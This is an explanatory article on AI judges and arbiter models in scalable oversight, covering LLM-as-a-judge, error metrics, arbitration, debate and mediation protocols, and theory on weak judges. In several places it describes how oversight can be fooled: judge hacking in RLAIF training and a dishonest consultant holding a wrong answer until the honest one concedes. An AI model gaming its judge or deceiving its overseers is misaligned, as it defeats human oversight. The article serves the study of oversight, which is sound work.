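# AI Judges and Independent Arbiter Models in Scalable Oversight

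## What an AI judge is and why oversight needs one

An AI judge is a language model that reads another model's output and returns a verdict on it. The verdict can be a score, a choice between two answers, or a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". An arbiter is a judge that decides between contradictory answers, none of which it produced.

Judges are one tool of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems when the supervisor is less capable than the system or cannot check all of its work. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which focused on the supervisor's limited time. Ideally, a user would spend a few hours inspecting an office-cleaning agent's work to decide its reward. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which only roughly track what the user cares about.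 *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to ability, focusing on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the field as the study of how less capable systems might oversee and control more capable ones.

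### Too much to check, and some of it too hard

Software companies are already short of time for human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The firm reached that target in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reverted stayed flat, which may mean that the automated review worked, or that reverts are a poor measure of the problems review misses.

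AI developers face the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

More reviewers would ease that problem but would not help where people lack the ability to judge. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the computer scientist Julian Michael asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than any human. If AlphaZero shows a single move, only a player of roughly its own strength can tell whether the move is good.

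Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty exceeds expert understanding. An AI judge is an obvious way to handle volume because it reads much faster than people, but it is a less obvious solution to difficulty. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, notes that judges cheap enough to run on everything will typically be weaker than the models they oversee, a difference known as the capability gap. AI judges may also only partly solve the volume problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no support for the idea that using AI to review code removes the difficulty of handling the review volume that AI creates. However,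 its data are correlational, and its interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI for help.

### A disputed patch and the forms of a verdict

Suppose model A rewrites a function that averages a list of response times and reports that its patch is correct. Model B reports that the patched function divides by zero when the list is empty. They can't both be right, so an arbiter must rule. The crux, or the specific point they disagree on, is what happens when the list is empty. Model B may have found a real bug, or it may have overlooked an earlier line that returns when the list is empty. If the project guarantees that nobody ever passes an empty list, B could also be right about the division but wrong about whether the patch is acceptable.

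*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic operation as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is any context the judge receives with it, and ŷ is the verdict. In the dispute, x is the patch with the two claims about it, and C might include the project's documentation and the rest of the code. If C omits the guarantee about empty lists, even an excellent arbiter can rule wrongly.

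The verdict can take several forms. In single-answer (or pointwise) grading, the judge sees the patch alone and gives it a score, such as 6 out of 10. In a pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. With a correctness label, it accepts or rejects the patch. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the first two. Single-answer scores can miss small differences and may drift when someone replaces the judge model, while pairwise comparison needs a number of pairs that grows with the square of the number of models compared.

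*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) converts scores and rankings into pairwise preferences by checking which answer came out higher. Preferences can't be fully converted back, because the preferred answer can be the better of two wrong ones. Correctness labels therefore matter most for oversight, where the goal is usually to learn whether an answer is right.

Any of these forms can include a reference answer, a known good solution for the judge to compare against, which helps a great deal. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in two orders for each question, and it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of the 20 trials. When the prompt included a reference solution, the count fell to 3. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more lasting problem is that references tend to be missing where people want a judge,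 because if they had a trustworthy answer key, they could score the model against it directly.

### How judges came into use

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, first proposed debate in 2018, with AI systems arguing against each other before a judge. They intended the judge to be human, and language models were too weak at the time to test the proposal in ordinary prose.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced AI feedback into training. Researchers at Anthropic had a model write two responses to a harmful prompt, then asked a model which response better fitted a written principle. They trained a preference model on those choices and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. About ten plain-language principles replaced human labels for harmlessness. The researchers called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

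A year later, Zheng and colleagues named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic study of it. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result helped make AI judges an accepted substitute for human raters. However, the study measured agreement about which answer people prefer, whereas an arbiter between A and B has to establish a fact about the patch.

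### What laboratories do with verdicts

People can use an AI judge's verdicts to measure models, reward them during training, or decide whether to rely on a particular output. For its internal statistics, for example, Anthropic measures success by having a Claude judge read another Claude model's coding sessions. The judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026.

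In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use an AI judge to provide the reward in training. The judge, a small Gemini model that stays fixed throughout, reads a solution to a mathematics problem and votes eight times independently on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earns 0.75. Training shifts the model towards whatever earns more votes, including anything that merely fools the judge, a problem known as judge hacking.

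The best-documented case of reliance on individual outputs is OpenAI's code reviewer, which reads every pull request inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that access to the whole repository and the ability to run code helped the reviewer catch more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, than a model that sees only the changed lines. When it leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. This rate is decent evidence that engineers find the comments worth acting on, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

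Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and estimated that automated review of every change would have stopped about a third of them. That is a lot for a check that takes no engineer's time, but most of the bugs would still have got through. Trębacz and colleagues themselves worry that teams will start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### When judging is easier than solving

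Using a weaker model to check a stronger one makes sense only if checking takes less ability than doing the work, as it often does. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person who could never program a robot to do a backflip but can still see whether it did one. They compare this to the distinction in complexity theory between P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly.

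Writing a correct patch can take a broad search, but a single failing input, such as Model B's empty list, is enough to prove a patch wrong. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer recovered a large share of known serious issues while using a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. They tested it on problems that people had already confirmed, so the result does not extend to unnoticed flaws. Confirming that a patch is right is harder, because Model A's claim covers every input the function could receive.

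There are other places where the advantage shrinks or disappears:

- The flaw may be too subtle for the judge to see, or, as with the Go move, the quality of an answer may depend on consequences the judge cannot work out.
- The decisive evidence may lie outside the text. You and colleagues mention code patches that a judge has to execute, because reading them does not reveal what they do to files or to a running system.
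- A proposed answer can mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues report an elementary mathematics question that GPT-4 solved when asked on its own and misjudged when it saw other models' wrong answers.
- The author may be a model. With smaller thinking budgets, OpenAI's reviewer lost accuracy faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

The last finding is concerning because the reviewer is mainly meant for model-written code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest it may reflect a shift in how hard the two kinds of code are to verify. They also compare how often the reviewer raises useful issues on each kind in normal use, and have so far seen no serious weakening.

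When the judge cannot settle a question from the answer alone, other models can supply arguments. In debate, two models argue against each other before the judge, which may be a person or a weaker model. A critic is a model that looks for flaws in a proposed answer and reports them to the judge. In consultancy, the baseline, a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. Ordinary AI reviewers are in daily use, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory running such a scalable oversight protocol in production.

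### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Whether any of this helps depends on error rates, and accuracy, the usual summary figure, can hide the errors that matter. Suppose an arbiter rules on 100 disputed patches like the one above, and thorough testing later establishes the ground truth, meaning the correct label for each patch. The numbers here are invented.

| | Arbiter accepts | Arbiter rejects | Total |
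|---|---|---|---|
| Patch is correct | 76 | 4 (false rejects) | 80 |
| Patch is faulty | 12 (false accepts) | 8 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (76 + 8) / 100, or 84%. The false accept rate is the share of faulty patches that the arbiter accepts, 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false reject rate is the share of correct patches that it rejects, 4 out of 80, or 5%. So an arbiter with 84% accuracy can still accept most of the faulty patches, and one that accepted every patch would have 80% accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the share of patches that are faulty. If half were faulty and both error rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall to 67.5%.

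Macro-F1 corrects for some of this by giving the two classes equal weight. The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that are right) with recall (the share of the class's members that the judge finds). Using the table, it is twice the number of right verdicts for the class, divided by that doubled number plus all the errors. For correct patches that gives 152 / (152 + 16), or 0.90, and for faulty ones 16 / (16 + 16), or 0.50. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.70. The arbiter that accepts everything gets 0.89 and 0, for an average of 0.44. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports macro-F1 because accuracy would overrate judges that default to one verdict.

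The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely verdicts and truth move together. To compute it, multiply the two counts of right verdicts together and subtract the product of the two counts of errors. Then divide by the square root of the product of four totals: correct patches (80), faulty patches (20), acceptances (88) and rejections (12). For this arbiter that gives

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{76 \times 8 - 12 \times 4}{\sqrt{80 \times 20 \times 88 \times 12}} \approx 0.43$$

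A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0, and one that is always wrong has an MCC of −1. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and is less distorted than accuracy when one class is much larger. They track MCC during training and treat a fall in it as the sign of judge hacking.

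A stricter arbiter might accept 68 of the 80 correct patches and only 4 of the 20 faulty ones. Its accuracy would again be 84%, but its macro-F1 would rise to 0.78 and its MCC to 0.58. Most people would prefer this arbiter, though the choice depends on what the verdicts are for. Elasky and colleagues argue that in training, a false accept teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false reject only withholds reward from good work. The priorities are nearly reversed for a deployed reviewer, because every false reject is a false alarm that wastes an engineer's time, and engineers who get too many stop using the tool. Trębacz and colleagues therefore let their reviewer miss some bugs to keep its comments reliable. They treat designing such a reviewer as a separate problem from designing the over-sensitive checkers that OpenAI uses in training.

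## Ruling between two contradictory answers

An arbiter is used only when models disagree, so it can help only in those cases. How much it helps depends on how often the models disagree and how often the better model is right when they do.

### When an arbiter is worth calling

Suppose a question has two possible answers. Model A picks the right one 80% of the time and Model B 70%, and their mistakes are independent. A is right and B wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and B is right and A wrong in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. So they disagree in 38% of cases, and A is right in 63% of those (24/38).

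If A is known to be the better model, always taking its answer gives 80% accuracy, so an arbiter has to beat 80%. Both models are right in 56% of cases, and exactly one is right in another 38%. If the arbiter picks the right answer in a share *q* of those disagreements, overall accuracy is 0.56 + 0.38*q*.

| Arbiter's accuracy on disagreements | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 75.0% |
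| 63% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 86.4% |
| 100% | 94.0% |

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the more accurate model is right 63% of the time, so an arbiter must do better than that to improve on always trusting that model. Settling disagreements by coin toss would lower accuracy from 80% to 75%. Even a perfect arbiter would reach only 94% accuracy, because both models give the same wrong answer to the other 6% of questions and there is no disagreement to rule on. That share grows if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

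The accuracy an arbiter needs to be useful also rises as the gap between the models' accuracy widens. If A were right 90% of the time and B still 70%, A would be right in 79% of their disagreements, and an arbiter would have to be right more often than that to improve on always choosing A. If both were right 80% of the time, any arbiter accuracy above 50% would be an improvement. Arbiters are therefore most useful between models of similar ability.

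### Checking that the answers really conflict

Two models can fail to agree without contradicting each other. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a rule-based "Arbitrator" for allocating donor kidneys, built on two statistical models that each certify an action or abstain. When both certified an action, they chose the same one for 98.0% of kidneys. In most cases where they did not agree on an action, at least one model had abstained. Accepting one model's certification when the other abstained raised the share of kidneys the rules could resolve from about 79% to 93.5%, without requiring a choice between opposing answers.

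Two answers can also look contradictory when both are true. The two claims about the averaging patch, for example, are both true if the project never allows an empty list. The arbiter should first restate the claims so that they can't both be true. In this case, one answer would claim that the function works on every input the project allows, and the other that it fails on at least one of them.

Logic can expose contradictions even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, write such a check as a rule about a model *f*:

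$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

Here P is a relation between questions, one that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the true answers must satisfy if P holds. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The same reasoning applies to two models, because their answers to the same yes-or-no question must match if both are right.

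The person running the check can be far weaker than the model. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns. A beginner can see that rotating or mirroring such a board doesn't change the game. The engine scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions cut the failures only three- to sevenfold. A method designed to find failures uncovered up to nine times more than random sampling.

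However, a consistency check can't show which answer is wrong, because it compares the answers only with each other and not with the truth. If the model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, the first forecast may be too high, the second too low, or both may be off. Passing the check also proves little, because a model can be consistently wrong. Consistency checks are an easy way to find cases for an arbiter, but the arbiter still needs some other way to decide them.

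### Finding the crux and hiding the authors

The next step is to narrow the dispute to its crux. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has each model list every concrete conflict between its reasoning and the other model's, whether over a number, a concept or an unstated assumption, and assess which side has the stronger argument on each.

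One of their examples shows why this helps a weak judge. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and the question asks for the correct intermediate result. GPT-4o answered 6 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also chose 6 when working alone. In the debate, Claude gave a complete solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, while GPT-4o offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out one of the sevens. GPT-4o-mini could then decide between them by counting the numbers in each expression.

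The arbiter should not learn which model wrote which answer, since it may then rule on reputation. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims made in peer reviews, two models label each claim, and a human arbiter rules where they disagree. The arbiter sees both labels without the models' names, in an order shuffled separately for each claim. Shuffling matters because judges can favour an answer for its position.

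An arbiter that wrote one of the answers is not independent, even if the answers are shown without names. *EvasionBench* (2026), a dataset of managers' answers on earnings calls, used Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as annotators. They disagreed on 3,645 samples (16.1%), which were then decided by a vote among the same two models and GPT-5.2. If each annotator backs its own label, GPT-5.2 casts the deciding vote. *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms*, a literature study, had three models classify abstracts and called one of them again when all three differed on certain labels. The paper acknowledges that this settled the label without adding an independent adjudicator.

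### Which verdicts to allow

An arbiter that can only choose A or B is wrong whenever neither is right. In *Peerify*, the human arbiter upheld GPT-5-mini in about 49% of disagreements and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 41%. In roughly one in ten, both models were wrong and the arbiter supplied a third label.

The patch dispute needs at least five verdicts:

- **A is right:** the patch works on every allowed input.
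- **B is right:** an empty list is allowed and crashes the function.
- **Neither is right:** an earlier line catches empty lists, but the patch gives a wrong average for some other input.
- **The evidence conflicts:** the documentation rules out empty lists, while one of the project's own tests passes one in.
- **Cannot tell:** nothing available says which inputs the project allows.

The last two call for different responses. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) points out that looking for more evidence can fix the problem when evidence is missing, but not when a judge ignores half of the evidence it already has.

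A judge may pick a side even when it can answer that the evidence conflicts. Xu gave four recent models factual claims with evidence collected by human annotators, and offered four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "conflicting", or "not enough evidence". The prompt explained at length when to answer "conflicting", told the judge not to label such cases "refuted", and gave three worked examples. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, the models still chose "supported" or "refuted" in 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, an error Xu calls "cherry-pick override". When the prompt only listed the four verdicts with brief definitions, the range rose to between 59% and 64%.

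One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. An earlier panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so the verdict would have passed a simple confidence threshold.

To test whether the judges had missed the conflict or had seen it and ruled anyway, Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. The question didn't mention verdicts, and it required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra identified both sides in 29 of the 44 cases it had got wrong in this way, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The test was too unreliable on the other two models to count. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore recognise the conflict when asked directly, but it is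 less clear whether they had recognised it when they produced the original verdicts.

Making the judge list the evidence on each side before ruling helped three of the four models, but it corrected at most about half of the errors. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it also raised the rate of false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided claims from 9% to 20%. In 13 of the 27 cases where the three-judge panel wrongly picked a side, one judge had declined to pick one and the other two outvoted it. Letting a single "conflicting" vote block a one-sided verdict cut the panel's override rate from 18.7% to 10%, but it also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

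The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because people also disagree about which claims are "conflicting". Two reviewers relabelled 20 claims for Xu and did not agree on any that should stay in that class. The effect of the wording is easier to trust because it was measured with the same judges on the same claims. Anyone who wants an arbiter to use these verdicts should define them and tell it not to force a winner.

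### What sways the ruling

Once the verdicts are fixed, the arbiter has to weigh the evidence. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) studied which cues models follow when evidence conflicts. They generated series of risk readings and written summaries that pointed to opposite predictions, with only one source matching the truth. The seven open-weight models they tested followed the more recent source fairly reliably, but did worse when the useful cue was a warning that one source was corrupted or incomplete. The models also tended to give more weight to evidence that came later in the prompt.

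Models did worst when they were given a forecast from an external tool that was always wrong. When the correct readings came before the forecast, several Qwen3 and Gemma models scored close to zero, although they could answer almost perfectly from the readings alone. Llama and Mistral were much less affected. These models have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for current frontier judges. Still, an arbiter that receives a test report on a patch should check what the test ran before treating the report as decisive.

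An arbiter also has its own beliefs about the dispute. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about claims without showing them evidence. They then measured how often each model corrected its wrong answers when given accurate evidence, and how often it kept its right answers when given doctored evidence. Only DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more likely to be corrected by accurate evidence than misled by doctored evidence. Llama3-8B was misled far more often than it was corrected.

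Knowing more did not protect a model from doctored evidence. On their own, Qwen3-32B was right about 87.7% of the claims and DeepSeek-v3 about 64.2%, but with doctored evidence they fell to 44.7% and 45.1%. In an arbitration, each side supplies evidence for its own answer and at least one side is usually wrong, so resistance to bad evidence matters at least as much as knowledge when choosing an arbiter.

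### A rule with thresholds, and a record of the grounds

Some systems turn the final decision into an explicit rule. Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, proposes one for diagnosing machinery from vibration data. A simple statistical model gives a diagnosis first. A language model then sees that diagnosis along with the measurements and charts, and gives its own. The rule uses both models' confidence, a minimum confidence θ and a required lead Δ:

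1. If the diagnoses match, accept them provided that the higher of the two confidences is at least θ.
2. If they differ, accept the language model's diagnosis provided that its confidence is at least θ and exceeds the statistical model's by at least Δ.
3. Otherwise, abstain and ask for a manual review or more data.

This example uses θ = 0.7 and Δ = 0.2, values chosen here for illustration. In one of Wu's cases, the statistical model diagnosed a gear fault with 46.6% confidence and the language model diagnosed looseness with 85%. The language model leads by 38.4 percentage points, so its diagnosis, which was correct, would be accepted. If the statistical model had been 70% confident, the lead would have been 15 points, less than Δ, and the case would have gone to a person.

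When the two models disagree, the rule never selects the statistical model's answer, however confident that model is. The language model is also judging an answer it produced, so it is not an independent arbiter. Wu reports that accuracy rose from 67.1% with the statistical model alone to 95.7% with the full system. The comparison does not include the language model alone, so it is hard to tell how much the rule itself contributed.

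A rule like this records how confident each side was, but a reviewer will also want to know why one side won. *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes PhenoAIR, a system that infers how a drug works from images of treated cells. It keeps a running record of the evidence for and against each candidate mechanism. An arbiter model rules from that record and can't gather new evidence. A fixed program then checks the ruling and rejects any candidate without adequate support in the record. If no known mechanism qualifies, the system can answer "novel", its equivalent of "neither".

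For the patch, a useful record would include the crux, the tested input, the line of documentation the arbiter relied on, and the verdict. If the verdict turns out to be wrong, a reviewer can see whether the arbiter misread the code or never received the guarantee about empty lists.

### Mediation instead of a ruling

All of this still leaves a weak judge deciding between stronger models, which may be what it does worst. Jiang and colleagues' protocol, Disagreement Resolution, borrows an idea from human mediation and has the disputing models, called consultants, try to settle the matter themselves.

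Two consultants answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists the conflicts, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this for up to five turns, stopping as soon as they agree. The judge then reads their final positions and gives the verdict, and may reject an answer even if both consultants agree on it. In the debates used for comparison, each side must defend its original answer throughout.

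A consultant can make four moves. If it holds the right answer, it can keep it (persistence) or abandon it (overthinking). If it holds the wrong one, it can switch to the right one (recovery) or keep it (stubbornness). The process has three possible outcomes:

- **Truth consensus:** one consultant persists, the other recovers, and both end up right.
- **Agreement trap:** one overthinks, the other is stubborn, and both end up wrong.
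- **Disagreement collapse:** the turns run out with the consultants still apart, either because neither moved or because they swapped sides.

The judge's accuracy is then approximately

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{agr}})\,P_{\text{TC}} + (1-\varepsilon_{\text{dis}})\,\mathbb{E}\left[q \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{DC}}\right]$$

P<sub>TC</sub> is the probability of a truth consensus, and ε<sub>agr</sub> is the chance that the judge rejects an answer the consultants agree on. The second term covers disputes that are still open, marked by the indicator **1**<sub>DC</sub>. In these disputes, *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side, and ε<sub>dis</sub> is the chance that it picks an answer neither side holds. Agreement traps add nothing, except in the rare case where the judge overrules the consultants and happens to be right.

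In the experiments, the second term was close to zero. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 of 619 disputes were still open at the end. The judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the other 607. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants agreed on the correct answer.

The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Two much weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, averaged 19.6% accuracy on these questions without help. They averaged 62.1% with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate. When they saw an argument from each consultant but the consultants had no exchange, they averaged 57.0%.

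That result looks less impressive next to simple baselines. Exactly one consultant was right in each disagreement, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better. Always trusting the stronger consultant in each pair would have scored 64.6%, which is higher than Disagreement Resolution scored. Mediation beat this baseline with GLM and Kimi (67.6%, against 64.9% for trusting Kimi) but fell below it with GPT-4o and Claude (56.5%, against 64.4% for trusting Claude).

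Mediation looks better when nobody knows which model to trust. Jiang and colleagues reran the comparison on samples where each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions and scored between 59.6% and 76.5% on two of the three question sets. On the third, Humanity's Last Exam, it scored between 34.4% and 51.6%. With GPT-4o and Claude, that was clearly worse than picking one of the two answers at random, so on these questions the consultants persuaded each other to drop the right answer more often than to adopt it.

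The benefit also depends on how strong the judge is. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. This fits the formula, since a better judge gets more out of a debate but has little to do once the consultants agree.

### Where mediation's assumptions can fail

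Jiang and colleagues also prove that mediation beats debate for sufficiently weak judges, provided that the consultants are well calibrated. They show that the probability of a truth consensus is at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared gap between a consultant's confidence in the right answer and the outcome (1 if the consultant ends up choosing that answer, 0 if not). This bound is above zero only if β is below 0.125. Averaging the scores they report for each move, weighted by how often the move occurred, gives a β of roughly 0.24 to 0.27 for the four consultants. A model that always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25. The measured gains may be real, but the theorem doesn't explain them because the consultants are too poorly calibrated for the bound to apply usefully.

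A second assumption is that at least one consultant starts with the right answer. The experiments guaranteed this by using the answer key to select questions, which nobody can do in practice. When both consultants are wrong, the formal protocol gives them no way to reach the right answer, because each can only keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge may reject both answers, but a judge that almost always accepts an agreed answer is unlikely to do so.

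The most important assumption for oversight is that the consultants are honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and they argue that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable when a model is dishonest. When they made consultants more persuasive or more eager to agree, the number of correct verdicts stayed between 84 and 90 out of 126, but none of these tests gave a consultant the goal of defending a wrong answer.

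Mediation may be more vulnerable than debate to a dishonest consultant, which can keep its answer until the honest one switches. The judge then receives two arguments for the same wrong answer and none for the right one. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants and GPT-4o-mini as judge, about 40% of final answers were wrong even without deliberate deception, yet the judge departed from the consultants' agreed answer in only two of 365 cases. In a debate, the honest side can't concede, so the judge at least hears the case for the right answer.

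## What a weak judge can decide in theory

Hearing the case for the right answer helps a judge only if it can recognise a good case. Theorists have therefore asked how hard a question a weak judge can decide correctly by listening to two stronger debaters. Their results show that it can decide surprisingly hard questions, but all of them assume the judge is right about the small question left at the end of the debate.

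### The debate game

Irving and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most useful true information. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical. In one of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater who switches to another line of argument loses, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

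In a debate, the full case for an answer is a tree of every point and every possible reply, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong, because a strong debater would have taken a better branch if there was one.

### Narrowing a large claim to one step

Counting prime numbers shows how this works when the judge can do very little. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob challenges a wrong one.

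| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks that her sums add up, notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. If Alice had said six, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob would have had nothing to challenge. Each challenge halves the range, so about 30 challenges are enough for all the numbers up to a billion, and the judge still tests only one number.

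Irving and colleagues turn this into a theorem by modelling the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in P. If a single model supplies a solution to check, the judge can reach NP. In a debate, Alice wins if she has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until the judge accepts:

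$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the debaters' statements, and *H* is the judge's final check. Complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE has this form, with a number of moves that grows polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. So if both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE.

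Nobody expects real models to solve all of PSPACE, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. It implies that a weak judge need not limit what the system can decide, provided that the debaters are strong enough and play well.

For questions that debate still cannot settle, one proposal is that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. If a debate about a game allows only 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will run too long to settle, then prove it by keeping the game going for 100 moves while Bob tries to end it. This gives debate its own version of the "cannot tell" verdict. But if the judge accepts weak justifications for ignorance, every debate could end this way.

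### Making honesty affordable

The PSPACE theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the prime-counting example, an honest Alice has to know the exact number of primes in every range she is asked about. A protocol could therefore be sound in theory and still require an honest model to do a search that no real computer could finish.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) remove this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, their honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to solve it and win the debate, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. For a million-step problem, that is roughly 20 times as many steps, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is.

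They use a legal contract as an example. One misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage matters, but no expert can read thousands of full contracts to produce training labels. With their protocol, the expert would see a few sentences, however long the contract was.

The guarantee holds only if the model can write out its complete reasoning in a form that people could check, given enough time. Both debaters must also be able to predict what a person would say about any given step, though the protocol doesn't trust them to report those predictions honestly. The theory allows for noisy human judgements, where the same question sometimes gets different answers. However, it defines the correct answer as the one that extensive human checking would endorse, so it doesn't account for people being consistently wrong.

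### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out everything takes a lot of work. For a large code change, the coding model would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debates that split a claim into subclaims, as in the prime example, avoid this because the debaters expand only the part in dispute.

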